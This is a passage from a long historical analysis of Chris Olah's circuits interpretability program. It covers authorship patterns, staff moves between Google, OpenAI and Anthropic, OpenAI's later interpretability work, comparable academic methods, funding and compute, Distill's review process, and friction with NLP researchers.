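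Olah is an author of all fourteen papers, first on five and last on nine. The equivariance article of December 2020 is the latest that lists him first. Machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior researcher last, so the order suggests that he was increasingly leading other people's projects.

People who worked for one of the three laboratories at some point fill 99 of the 102 places, or 97%. This counts Satyanarayan, who was a visiting researcher at Google. The exceptions are Katherine Ye, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. Leaving out anyone who had left by the time the paper came out, or whose byline listed no employer, reduces the count to 83 places, or 81%. The 81% figure is probably too low as a measure of who paid, because people often finish a paper after leaving the job in which they did the research.

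Only three of the 39 people appear under more than one employer. Schubert moved from Google to OpenAI. Carter did too, and by March 2021 was at Observable, which makes data visualization tools. Olah is the only one who appears under both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The break between OpenAI and Anthropic was a little less sharp than this suggests. In 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan thanked Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson and Dario Amodei, who all later co-wrote the 2021 paper, for conversations about interpretability and safety. Carter also came back, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) names him with Olah in an item from its interpretability team.

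### Counting more widely

Olah is an author of every paper, but this is close to circular because the program is defined as the work he led. His website lists two other interpretability articles from these years, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* and *Understanding RL Vision*. Adding them brings the count to 16 papers and 41 authors, with Olah still on every paper, but it doesn't remove the circularity because they also come from his own record.

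Distill's output in 2020 is a better comparison because its authors included people with no connection to Olah. ML Anthology lists 13 items for that year, two of which are index pages for article series. Seven of the other 11 are about explaining or visualizing what a trained network does, and Olah is an author of five of them. The remaining two are *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, and none of their six authors worked on any of the program's papers.

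| What counts | Papers | With Olah | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's main papers, 2017 to 2021 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Distill articles on explaining networks, 2020 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| All Distill articles, 2020 | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Works cited in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | 39 | 4 | 10% |

The seven Distill articles on explaining networks have 34 author credits, shared among 14 people. Current or recent OpenAI staff hold 28 of those credits, or 82%. Under the narrow rule, they hold all 23 of the year's credits.

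Distill is still a biased sample, because Olah co-founded it. The last row of the table avoids that problem by counting the works that he and his co-authors cited in early 2018. Some of those works aren't about interpretability. His share is only 10%, even though researchers tend to cite themselves. Plenty of people were studying the insides of neural networks at that time, so the dependence on a few people was specific to circuits research.

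### What a byline leaves out

Counting names gives every author of a paper equal weight. Cammarata and colleagues warned that contributions to the different circuits papers are hard to separate, but their notes on who did what show how much each author's work could vary. Voss is listed as an author of *Curve Circuits* for helping to edit the text, and she is first author of two other articles in the thread.

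Schubert is listed on every paper before Anthropic's, so by a count of papers he was as central as Olah. The contribution notes credit him mainly with software, diagrams and technical help. It may be easier to hire another good engineer than another person with Olah's research ideas, but nobody tried to replace either of them, so the count can't show whether the program depended on them equally.

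Mordvintsev is on only two of the papers, but the 2018 article traces many of its ideas back to him. According to the contribution notes to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), Carter rather than Olah wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments. Ian Johnson inspired the original idea, and Olah made "essential technical contributions". Carter and Johnson were both at Google, where Olah no longer worked.

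Some of the people the program relied on weren't authors. Dean gave Olah his first job in the field, and Nielsen trained him. Distill needed someone else to handle papers by its own editors. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known machine learning researcher, did this for *Feature Visualization*, and its authors wrote that they could not have published it without him. Justin Gilmer and Phillip Isola did the same for the next two papers.

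Judging by the bylines, the open collaboration widened the group very little. Although the Slack channel was open to anyone, only nine people wrote the nine articles in the thread. Seven were the OpenAI regulars, and the other two, Egan and Lim, co-wrote one article with six of the regulars. Outsiders joined discussions and gave detailed comments on drafts, but no group of them published an article in the thread without Olah.

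### Who left OpenAI, and who stayed

Most of the colleagues who left OpenAI with Olah to start Anthropic came from outside his team. The best evidence about the team itself is the byline of the CLIP study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021). It lists Goh, Cammarata, Voss, Petrov and Radford at OpenAI and Carter at Observable, but gives no employer for Schubert or Olah.

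A byline sometimes lists where people did the work rather than where they were when it was published. This one seems to list where they were in March 2021, because Olah had done his part at OpenAI but has no employer beside his name. So four of the seven regulars were still at OpenAI three months after Olah left. Carter had left months earlier. Schubert may have left before the split, because the equivariance article, published the same month, already listed no employer for him.

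OpenAI therefore kept most of the people with the skills, and they still had access to its newest models, its computers and everything the team had written. The circuits program should have continued there if experienced staff and a rich employer were enough.

At first the program seemed to have survived Olah's departure. The Circuits thread produced four articles between March and December 2020 and five more between January and April 2021, after he had left. The CLIP study also appeared in those four months, bringing their total to six of the program's fourteen main papers. The last of the five articles, *Weight Banding*, was out by April 11, when it had been covered in *Distill*, an item in the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed.

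But Olah is an author of all six articles, and much of the research, including his own on curves, dated from before he left. The team seems to have been finishing its drafts, so the burst of articles is weak evidence of whether the four who stayed could start something new.

Transformer Circuits Thread dates the original series from March 2020 to April 2021. The last article number, nine, belongs to *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021). The group had planned three articles on curve detectors and published two. It had also just begun to look for larger structures. In *Branch Specialization*, published on April 5, it compared circuits to tiny veins and asked whether a network also has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. Finding such structures was one of Olah's main hopes for scaling the method up, but the thread ended within days of that article.

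### Did his departure end the thread?

The timing fits, but there are other possible causes. The most obvious is that Distill itself stopped. In July 2021 its editors announced a pause of at least a year, citing burnout among the volunteers who ran it as one reason, and the journal hasn't resumed regular publication.

The thread had then published nothing for about three months. That gap alone proves nothing, because nearly six months had passed between *Curve Detectors* and the equivariance article while Olah was still in charge. The remaining four may have had more articles in progress and lost the place to publish them. Distill's other series, on self-organizing systems, also published its last articles in 2021, and its authors had no part in the split at OpenAI.

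The pause explains why no more articles appeared in Distill, but not why none appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's group faced the same problem and set up its own website, where its members wrote that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill. OpenAI had a popular blog and plenty of engineers, so its researchers could have done something similar. The pause also wasn't fully independent of the people in question, because Olah had helped found the journal.

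A change of subject is a better explanation, and it could account for the end of a series about one vision model. By 2021 the most important new models were language models, and Goh had already moved on to CLIP. Even if Olah had stayed, the team might have dropped InceptionV1, as he did at Anthropic. But a change of subject doesn't explain why Olah published circuits work on language models in 2021 and the people at OpenAI didn't.

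The effect of losing Olah also can't be separated from the effect of losing his allies. Amodei had been one of the most senior research managers at OpenAI and had cared about interpretability for years. The four who stayed lost their team leader and a powerful supporter in the same month. They may have wanted to continue but found that nobody above them was interested, or they may have preferred other work. Cammarata, Goh and Voss stayed on good terms with the new group, which thanked them in its December 2021 paper.

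Google is a second, weaker example. When Olah left in 2018, Mordvintsev, who had started this line of work, stayed. Google staff did most of the work on *Activation Atlas* the next year, with Olah and Schubert. Carter then followed Olah to OpenAI. Mordvintsev's Distill articles in 2020 were about neural cellular automata, grids of simple cells that all follow the same learned rule and together grow into a picture. Google still had other interpretability researchers, but the work that led to circuits continued at OpenAI.

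The program moved with Olah both times he changed companies, and both times capable people stayed behind and did other things. Two cases with so many other differences can't prove that he was irreplaceable, but they make it hard to believe that the program would have continued at any of the companies no matter who left, as a product would.

At Anthropic, Olah needed people who understood language models and could write software for them. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the 2021 paper a team effort and names Olah, Elhage and Olsson as especially important to it. Nanda had left Anthropic by the time he recorded this, and the company's interpretability research continued and grew. Olah has not left, so it is unclear how the research would fare without him.

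Published tools and a freely available model allowed work on the unfinished questions about InceptionV1 to resume without anybody from the original team, but only after a gap of about three years. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* returned to the curve neurons in 2024, and its methods section stresses that the model had to be identical to the one in the original thread. It used Lucent to make the pictures. Swee Kiat Lim, one of the two outsiders who had written for the thread, created Lucent as a version of the Google group's software for a newer programming framework. The next year Matthew Bozoukov, working alone, took up branch specialization in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*.

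### OpenAI starts again

OpenAI's next major interpretability paper came out in May 2023, two years after the thread ended. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Steven Bills and nine colleagues tried to automate the slowest part of the old program, working out what each neuron responds to.

Their method gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passages of text marked with how strongly a neuron in a smaller model responded to each word. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the neuron's responses, such as "words about Canada". Using only that explanation and new text, GPT-4 then predicts how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. The explanation is scored by comparing these predictions with the real responses, and a score near 1 means that it predicts the neuron well.

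Cammarata had once sorted images by hand to check one curve detector, while the new method generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. But only a little over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Most scored poorly, partly because so many neurons had several meanings. The paper also didn't describe how the weights connected neurons to one another, so it wasn't circuits research in the original sense.

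Two of the ten authors, Cammarata and Goh, came from the Clarity team. Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, were also authors and became important to the work that followed.

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, partly through interpretability research. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic.

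The interpretability research survived the breakup. In June 2024 Gao and eight colleagues published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike were still listed as authors, so most of the work must predate it. The autoencoder lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing. Goh was the only author from the Clarity team, though Radford, another author, had worked with the team on CLIP.

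Work on real circuits resumed in November 2025 with *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. Gao, Mossing and four others trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections to trace. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed every part of the model the task didn't need and could then understand what remained. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models of similar ability. However, such models are very expensive to train for what they can do, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a commercial model. None of the six authors had been on the Clarity team.

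OpenAI's researchers ended up working on problems that the company's own former team had set out. *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, suggested two ways to deal with neurons that have several meanings. Researchers might "unfold" a finished network into pure features, as sparse autoencoders try to do, or train networks that don't mix meanings in the first place, as the sparse models try to do. The essay doesn't deserve all the credit, because both ideas have other sources and Anthropic had published important work on sparse autoencoders in 2023.

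By December 2025 Mossing was leading the interpretability team, according to *Dan Mossing*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He says he is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches" that make models safer. OpenAI's undated job advertisement, *Researcher, Interpretability*, places the team within the company's safety department and offers $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. Applicants should have either a doctorate or research experience. The new researcher would be expected to steer the work toward "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability", a standard that the months spent on ten curve detectors might not have met.

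OpenAI's later interpretability work was closer to a new start than a recovery. The old team supplied two of the ten authors in 2023, one of nine in 2024, and none of six in 2025. Cammarata and Goh linked the two groups, and may have passed on much that the papers don't record. But OpenAI published no major interpretability research for two years after the Circuits thread ended, and no new kind of circuit for more than four. By then, most of the people doing the work had joined after Olah left.

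## Could universities or grants have carried the work?

Olah could have started his research career at a university. He told 80,000 Hours that he turned down a doctoral place with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal. Interpretability would have fitted in there, since Bengio co-wrote a 2016 paper on linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's outputs to find out what information the layer holds.

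A university later encouraged Olah to apply for a professorship. This surprised him, because he thought of universities as very traditional, and he took it as a sign that many institutions cared more about research than credentials. He didn't name the university or give a date, and encouragement to apply is much weaker evidence than an offer that a university would have hired him.

Olah advises people choosing between a doctorate and a company job to compare particular research groups and ask where they would learn most. Several university groups studied the insides of neural networks between 2017 and 2021, so we can see how close their work came to circuits research and who paid for it.

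### Labeling every neuron automatically

The nearest academic equivalent to the early circuits work came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to label the neurons of an image network without inspecting them one by one. David Bau, one of the two lead authors, was a doctoral student who had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, according to the author notes in a longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017).

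The group combined five existing collections of images in which people had marked what was where, often pixel by pixel. The labels covered objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials and textures, and the group added colors. For each neuron, a program finds the level of output that the neuron exceeds only 0.5% of the time. It marks the parts of every image where the neuron goes above that level, then compares the marked area with the area that people labeled as, say, "lamp":

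score = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels across all the images, people labeled 1,500 pixels as "lamp", and 500 pixels are in both areas. The two areas together cover 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The program tries more than a thousand concepts and gives the neuron the label with the highest score.

A neuron counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

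They also asked people to judge the labels for one network, AlexNet. For neurons in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the judges accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of the human ones. The method was weakest near the input, where there are few everyday words for what neurons detect. The Clarity team later did its most careful work in the early layers.

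An earlier paper had found that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as single neurons, which would make the neuron an arbitrary thing to study. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of their outputs. The mixtures carry the same information, so a network that undid the mixing in its next step would give the same answers as before. But the number of distinct concepts the program could detect fell by 80%, so single neurons were not an arbitrary choice, at least in that layer. This was good evidence for one of the assumptions behind circuits research, and a university group published it almost three years before *Zoom In*.

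The method needs no training and works on any convolutional network. The group used it to compare four network designs and many ways of training them, and found more concept detectors in the deeper designs. The Clarity team never attempted a comparison that broad.

However, the program only labels neurons. It doesn't show how the network computes a feature or how later layers use it, and it can only find concepts that someone has already marked in the images. It would probably have given a poor score or a misleading name to a neuron that detects fine detail beside smooth texture, like the ones Schubert, Voss and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

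### Switching neurons off and on

A neuron that fires wherever there is a tree may have no effect on how the network handles trees. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *GAN Dissection*, using generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from photographs, and both improve through the competition.

The researchers labeled the neurons of the image-generating network much as before. They then set small groups of neurons to zero or to a fixed high value and measured how many tree or door pixels disappeared or appeared. In a network that generated images of conference rooms, turning off 20 of a layer's 512 neurons removed most of the people, and turning off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only shrank or thinned out. Bau and colleagues guessed that the network had learned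 to treat chairs as essential to a conference room.

The work could also be used to improve generated images. In about ten minutes, one person could look at the pictures that excited each neuron most and find 20 neurons that caused ugly flaws. Turning those neurons off reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated images and real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. Turning off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17.

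Bau and colleagues found that forcing on the neurons for doors could add a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the wall, but never to the sky. Something in the later layers canceled the signal. The group couldn't explain how, and wrote that understanding the relationships between layers would take further work. At about the same time, the Clarity team was starting on that problem in its circuits research, by studying the weights between neurons.

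*GAN Dissection* also shows what a fixed list of concepts can miss. One neuron responded consistently to the white bars at the edges of letterboxed pictures. The program couldn't confidently name the neuron because nobody had made a label for that shape.

### Cause and effect in language models

Academics also worked on language models early. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released to the public. Most of the nine researchers were at Harvard or at universities in Israel, and Jesse Vig did his research at the Palo Alto Research Center, a corporate laboratory.

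Researchers studying a language model borrowed causal mediation analysis from medicine, where it separates a drug's direct effect on a disease from its indirect effects. For example, the drug may cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In the language model, the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head instead of aspirin.

After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through one component, they kept the word "nurse" but set that component to the value it would have had for "man". If the ratio rises, the component carries some of the effect. Researchers can measure this directly because they can run a network on the same sentence with and without the change.

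The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. On one set of test sentences, changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all 144, and the most important ones were in the middle layers. Of the top three, one attended to the person the stereotype would pick out, one to the words just after that person, and one to the other person in the sentence. Vig and colleagues had found which parts mattered and had some idea of what each did, but they left the paths between the parts to future work. Elhage and colleagues worked out some of these kinds of paths the next year, in much smaller models.

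*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, starts with a guess about the whole algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds the first two and then the third. They run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. Then they take the neurons they think hold the first sum and copy their values from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the network should now output 12 (9 + 3) instead of 6. When this works for many pairs of inputs, the researchers have strong evidence that those neurons hold the first sum.

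Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT, a Google language model, matched parts of the algorithm they proposed, but a simpler network did not. This work comes closest to circuits research in what it is meant to explain, and it sets a clear standard for success. But it requires researchers to propose an algorithm beforehand, whereas Cammarata and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves largely by reading its weights.

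| Work | What it explains | Main test | What a circuit would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | Which labeled concept a neuron matches | Overlap with areas marked by people | Cause, and connections to other neurons |
| *GAN Dissection* | Which neurons produce an object | Forcing neurons off and on | How later layers use or cancel the signal |
| Causal mediation analysis | Which components carry an effect | Giving one component its value for a different word | The paths between components |
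| Causal abstraction | Whether a network follows a proposed algorithm | Copying values from one run to another | An algorithm read from the weights |

So universities had people with the ability and the interest. The academic work tested cause and effect at least as rigorously as most of the Circuits thread, which relied on a few edits and one rebuilt circuit. But none of these groups tried to go through a whole network neuron by neuron and trace the connections. Each of their papers introduced a method and reported numbers that others could compare, a format that suited conferences better than the Clarity team's long case studies did.

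### Who was offering grants

The academic researchers had many funders. Bau and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Office of Naval Research, an MIT big data initiative, Toyota, Google and Amazon. NVIDIA gave them hardware, and Facebook paid for Bolei Zhou's fellowship. In 2017 Google was therefore supporting interpretability research by its own staff and, in a small way, at MIT.

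The acknowledgments in *GAN Dissection* give the NSF grant's title as "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations". The NSF was funding this research by early 2017, before Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published their article "Feature Visualization". So at least one public funder was interested in pictures of what neurons detect, although this grant tied them to the practical goal of better image recognition.

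*GAN Dissection* received support from the NSF, a laboratory that MIT runs with IBM, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's support came through its Explainable AI program, which began in 2017 and aimed to develop AI systems whose users could understand their decisions and judge when to trust them. Circuits research fits that aim awkwardly, because a detailed account of how a system detects curves does little to help an analyst who wants to know why it flagged a photograph. DARPA was evidently willing to interpret the aim broadly, since it supported research on a network that generates images of churches and kitchens. Olah's group might have qualified with the right university partner, but it would probably have had to promise something more immediately useful.

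Smaller sums paid for the work on language models. Sebastian Gehrmann held a Siebel Fellowship and Yonatan Belinkov had support from a Harvard initiative on the mind and brain, according to Vig and colleagues. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge faculty research grants from Facebook and Google. Much of the university funding thus also came from corporations, but the professors chose what to study and Google could not reassign them.

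Open Philanthropy, which had already given OpenAI a large general grant, was the funder most likely to want circuits research for its own sake. In 2021 it invited proposals for research on making deep learning systems safe, and Olah wrote the section on interpretability, so it described the work in his terms. But the call opened in the autumn, too late to have paid for any of the fourteen main circuits papers. It also relied on Olah's knowledge of what research to ask for, which he had gained during years when companies paid his salary.

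In 2017 or 2018, the difficulty with such a program would have been knowing what to fund, because Olah had no worked-out circuit to show anyone until he had been at OpenAI for some time. Money was available, since Open Philanthropy was already giving OpenAI several times what the Clarity team's salaries cost.

In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah compared choosing research topics to investing. He said that a researcher who works on what everybody considers important speeds it up by a week or a month. He preferred to look for ideas that the field undervalued, and called his belief that people can understand neural networks a big bet that most others weren't making. Panels of outside reviewers are poorly suited to funding such work, because their members tend to share the field's opinion. Another grant like the Thiel Fellowship could have funded Olah, but it wouldn't have paid for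 Schubert, Cammarata, Goh, Voss and Petrov.

### Did the research need a company's computers?

The usual argument for doing this research inside a company is access to large models. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that, by his own estimate, safety researchers who work on other people's models are probably one to three years behind. He said the gap depended heavily on where the researchers worked.

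At the favorable end, Olah had in mind a team that worked at a company training large models but didn't work closely with the people training them. Such a team might be six months to a year behind. It would have to wait for a finished model, build special software to examine it, and find engineers who knew how to run it. At the other end was a university laboratory with a couple of graphics processors and nobody who had trained even a moderately large model. Olah thought this gap was growing quickly.

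The work on GPT-2 fits his estimate fairly well. Vig and colleagues studied versions OpenAI had released in 2019, with up to 1.6 billion parameters. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many, and outsiders couldn't download it.

But the estimate has little bearing on the Circuits thread. Olah's team had access to some of the most advanced models in the world and chose to study InceptionV1, which dates from 2014 and was about six years old when *Zoom In* appeared. That is twice the lag in his worst case for a university. A university would not have had to rely on Google's copy, either. *Network Dissection* includes results for versions of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) that were trained from scratch on over a million images, so a well-equipped academic group could both make and study such a network in 2017.

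The need for a company is clearer for CLIP, which outsiders could study only after OpenAI released versions of it. A university could have trained the tiny models in Anthropic's 2021 paper, but not the large ones that informed its theory. Even Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would not have covered Anthropic's computing cluster, which Olah said at the time was costing tens of millions of dollars a year.

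When 80,000 Hours asked what people with small budgets could still do, Olah named interpretability, even though he had reason to stress the importance of large models because he was explaining why Anthropic needed to build them. He said that once somebody has trained a model, many people can study it. His only worry was how to give everyone access responsibly.

He also pointed to fields that had solved a similar problem. No single physics department could build CERN's particle accelerators, and no astronomer could put up a Hubble telescope, so scientists share them. AI research was changing from a subject like mathematics, where a doctoral student already has most of what is useful, into one with expensive equipment, and he thought researchers would have to organize their work differently. No such shared facility existed for large language models in 2021. The NSF has since funded one, the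 National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads at Northeastern University. Researchers elsewhere can use it to examine and alter the insides of large public models that they couldn't run themselves, but it doesn't give them access to models that companies keep private.

In 2025 Amodei went further than Olah had, writing that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computing resources. He was trying to recruit academics to the field, so he too had a reason to say this. But the record of 2017 to 2021 supports him, since universities didn't lack the computing for most of the program's main papers. They would also have needed several researchers and engineers who could spend years together on one old network, and a way to keep paying them while there was little to publish.

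### How academics received it

Amodei also thinks universities have been unfriendly to mechanistic interpretability. In a footnote to the same essay, he calls the resistance cultural and "bizarre", and mentions reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected a popular workshop on the subject "on seemingly pretextual grounds". He qualifies the reports with "if true", and doesn't name anyone involved or give the organizers' reasons.

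This is weak evidence. Conferences turn down many workshops, and the rejection didn't keep the subject out of academic meetings for long. NeurIPS, a conference of equal standing, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in December 2025. Selection at these conferences is also inconsistent. Olah recalled an experiment in which two sets of NeurIPS reviewers judged the same papers, and each set accepted only half of the papers the other had accepted.

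Other evidence suggests that academia accepted this kind of research. Leading conferences published *Network Dissection* in 2017 and the paper by Geiger and colleagues in 2021, so reviewers didn't object to research on what neurons do. A university had also approached Olah as a possible professor. The circuits researchers' style of long visual essays without a benchmark seems to have met more resistance, and a dispute over how well they engaged with academic literature added to it.

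Even mild resistance could matter to a young academic. Olah noted that people in other fields sometimes underrate computer scientists because they publish at conferences instead of in journals. The Circuits thread appeared at neither a conference nor an established journal. A doctoral student who wrote one of its articles might have struggled to explain to a hiring committee what kind of publication it was. The salaries of Olah's colleagues at OpenAI didn't depend on how academics classified the articles.

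### Outside the companies in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the field had spread beyond a few employers. Amodei listed teams at several major AI companies and a few specialist companies, as well as nonprofits, academics and independent researchers. He also wrote that the field needed many more academics and independent researchers, which suggests that the companies still did a large share of the work.

The academic methods have lasted. Geiger and colleagues later presented causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Icard and Jacqueline Harding apply it to the philosophical question of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) cites at least six papers with Geiger as first author, published between 2020 and 2025. These citations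 show that researchers still work on the theory, but not that anyone outside the companies is using it to reverse-engineer a large model.

Independent researchers have done some work on circuits in the original sense, but not much. The studies of InceptionV1 from 2024 and 2025 depended on a network that anyone can download. Researchers who want to trace circuits in a current commercial model, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, still need to work for the company that owns the model or get its permission.

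## How did laboratory employment shape the research?

Olah's group didn't depend on academic hiring committees, so it could publish mostly in Distill, and later on its own website, rather than at conferences.

### Review at Distill and at Anthropic

Distill was an unusual peer-reviewed journal. Under its final policy, an editor took up to four weeks to decide whether a submission suited the journal, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers judged the writing and design as well as the science. They worked on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Distill published their reviews with the article. Readers could later raise objections on GitHub, and Distill could print a serious one in the margin if the author ignored it.

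When Distill's editors wrote articles for the journal, the researchers who replaced them as editors had to be at arm's length from the authors. That separation was sometimes limited, since Goodfellow worked at Google when he handled *Feature Visualization*. Distill had no written review policy for its early articles. Selection for the Circuits thread was less strict than for the rest of the journal, because earlier contributors decided which articles to include. It is unclear how much formal review each Circuits article received.

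Distill gave the group more room than a conference would have. It set no word limit, while a conference paper of eight or nine pages could not have held the evidence on ten curve detectors or the interactive diagrams. Its editors estimated that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. In an editorial, Distill (2018) also urged authors to publish notebooks that run in a browser so that readers could easily repeat a result, which few conference reviewers do. The statistics blog post *new open access journal on visualization and interaction* (2023) gives one reader's impression that Distill's interactive articles probably had more impact than conventional papers on the same topics.

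When Distill (2021) announced its pause, the editors acknowledged that critics thought it published too many of its editors' own articles and saw this as a sign of corruption. The editors said they had held back several of their articles to avoid the charge. Olah and Cammarata helped to draft the announcement. The editors had come to think that most papers were better self-published, because comments from colleagues tend to arrive faster and help more than formal reviews. But they conceded that formal review can catch errors and push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism.

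Five months later Anthropic's group opened its own site, which had no journal-style review. The group asked colleagues and outsiders for comments before publishing. In 2022 it invited outside researchers to respond to its paper on toy models and published their remarks, including some replications, below the text. But the group chose the commenters, and none of them could require another experiment before a paper was published. Distill's editors had warned that outside co-authors may feel less comfortable when an article appears on one organization's own site. The first long paper on Anthropic's site had 25 authors, all of whom worked at the company.

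It is hard to show that having less outside review did much damage to the results. The clearest known error, a miscomputed diagram in the 2021 paper, came from a software bug that a conference reviewer would probably have missed too. The group published a correction. Reviewers do reliably ask how a paper relates to earlier work, and the group faced less of that pressure than an academic team would have.

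Company employment made it possible for researchers to publish in unusual formats, but not necessary, since researchers at Google and OpenAI also regularly publish at conferences. Distill's editors concluded in 2021 that conservative institutions had not come to accept such formats. This mattered less to researchers on a company salary.

### Two communities studying language models

The lack of contact mattered more once the group moved from images to language. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that worked on the same problems and barely talked to each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community, which works in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

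NLP researchers were publishing on the internal workings of language networks by 2016. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They studied attention heads and single neurons, and debated whether their methods showed causes or only correlations. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from the saliency maps that dominated research on image networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in that field, but in language research it continued what others were already doing. They call the split between the two groups a historical accident, in which a movement with its own goals turned to language networks without engaging the people who already studied them.

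Others followed the group into language models. Many came from outside machine learning and were worried about the risks of AI. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 these newcomers mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken their silence for lack of interest.

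One of their examples is activation patching, the current name for copying values between runs of a network. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both done this by 2020, but in his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from 2022. By 2023 NLP researchers were complaining on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked with Vig, objected that one paper ignored about five years of earlier research, although that paper came from a different group than Olah's.

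Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made a similar complaint in 2023. He thought the field's interpretability researchers were too concentrated in a few places and relied too much on personal ties and a single forum. He had often heard them tell beginners to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. One of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability he co-wrote dealt with circuits.

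Casper's most detailed example was superposition. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations, which mix several factors in the same neurons, and many later papers studied how to separate them. In 2016 another group used the word "superposition" for the way a model stores a word with several meanings. Casper argued that *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* hardly engaged with this research, and that their new vocabulary then kept two groups of researchers from reading each other's work. He added that Anthropic's later work on superposition discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

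Readers of Casper's post replied that groups often give the same idea different names, and that a new description can be productive. One said that to call the work a repeat, Casper would have to find an older paper with similar experiments and the same conclusions. Casper answered that isolation usually does harm, and that the terminology had confused him. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, defenders of mechanistic work also told their NLP critics that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

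The complaint about citations is well supported. The stronger complaint, that the research repeated old results, applies more to the wider community than to the group's main papers. Neither Casper nor Saphra and Wiegreffe identify an earlier account of how a network builds a curve detector or an induction head. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the induction head work went beyond previous studies, which had described individual attention heads but not how pairs of them interact.

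Laboratory employment cannot explain most of the separation between circuits research and NLP. A salary made it easier for researchers to work without NLP reviewers' approval, but many of the people posting on forums didn't work for a laboratory. Vision researchers would also have been outsiders to NLP if they had worked at a university.

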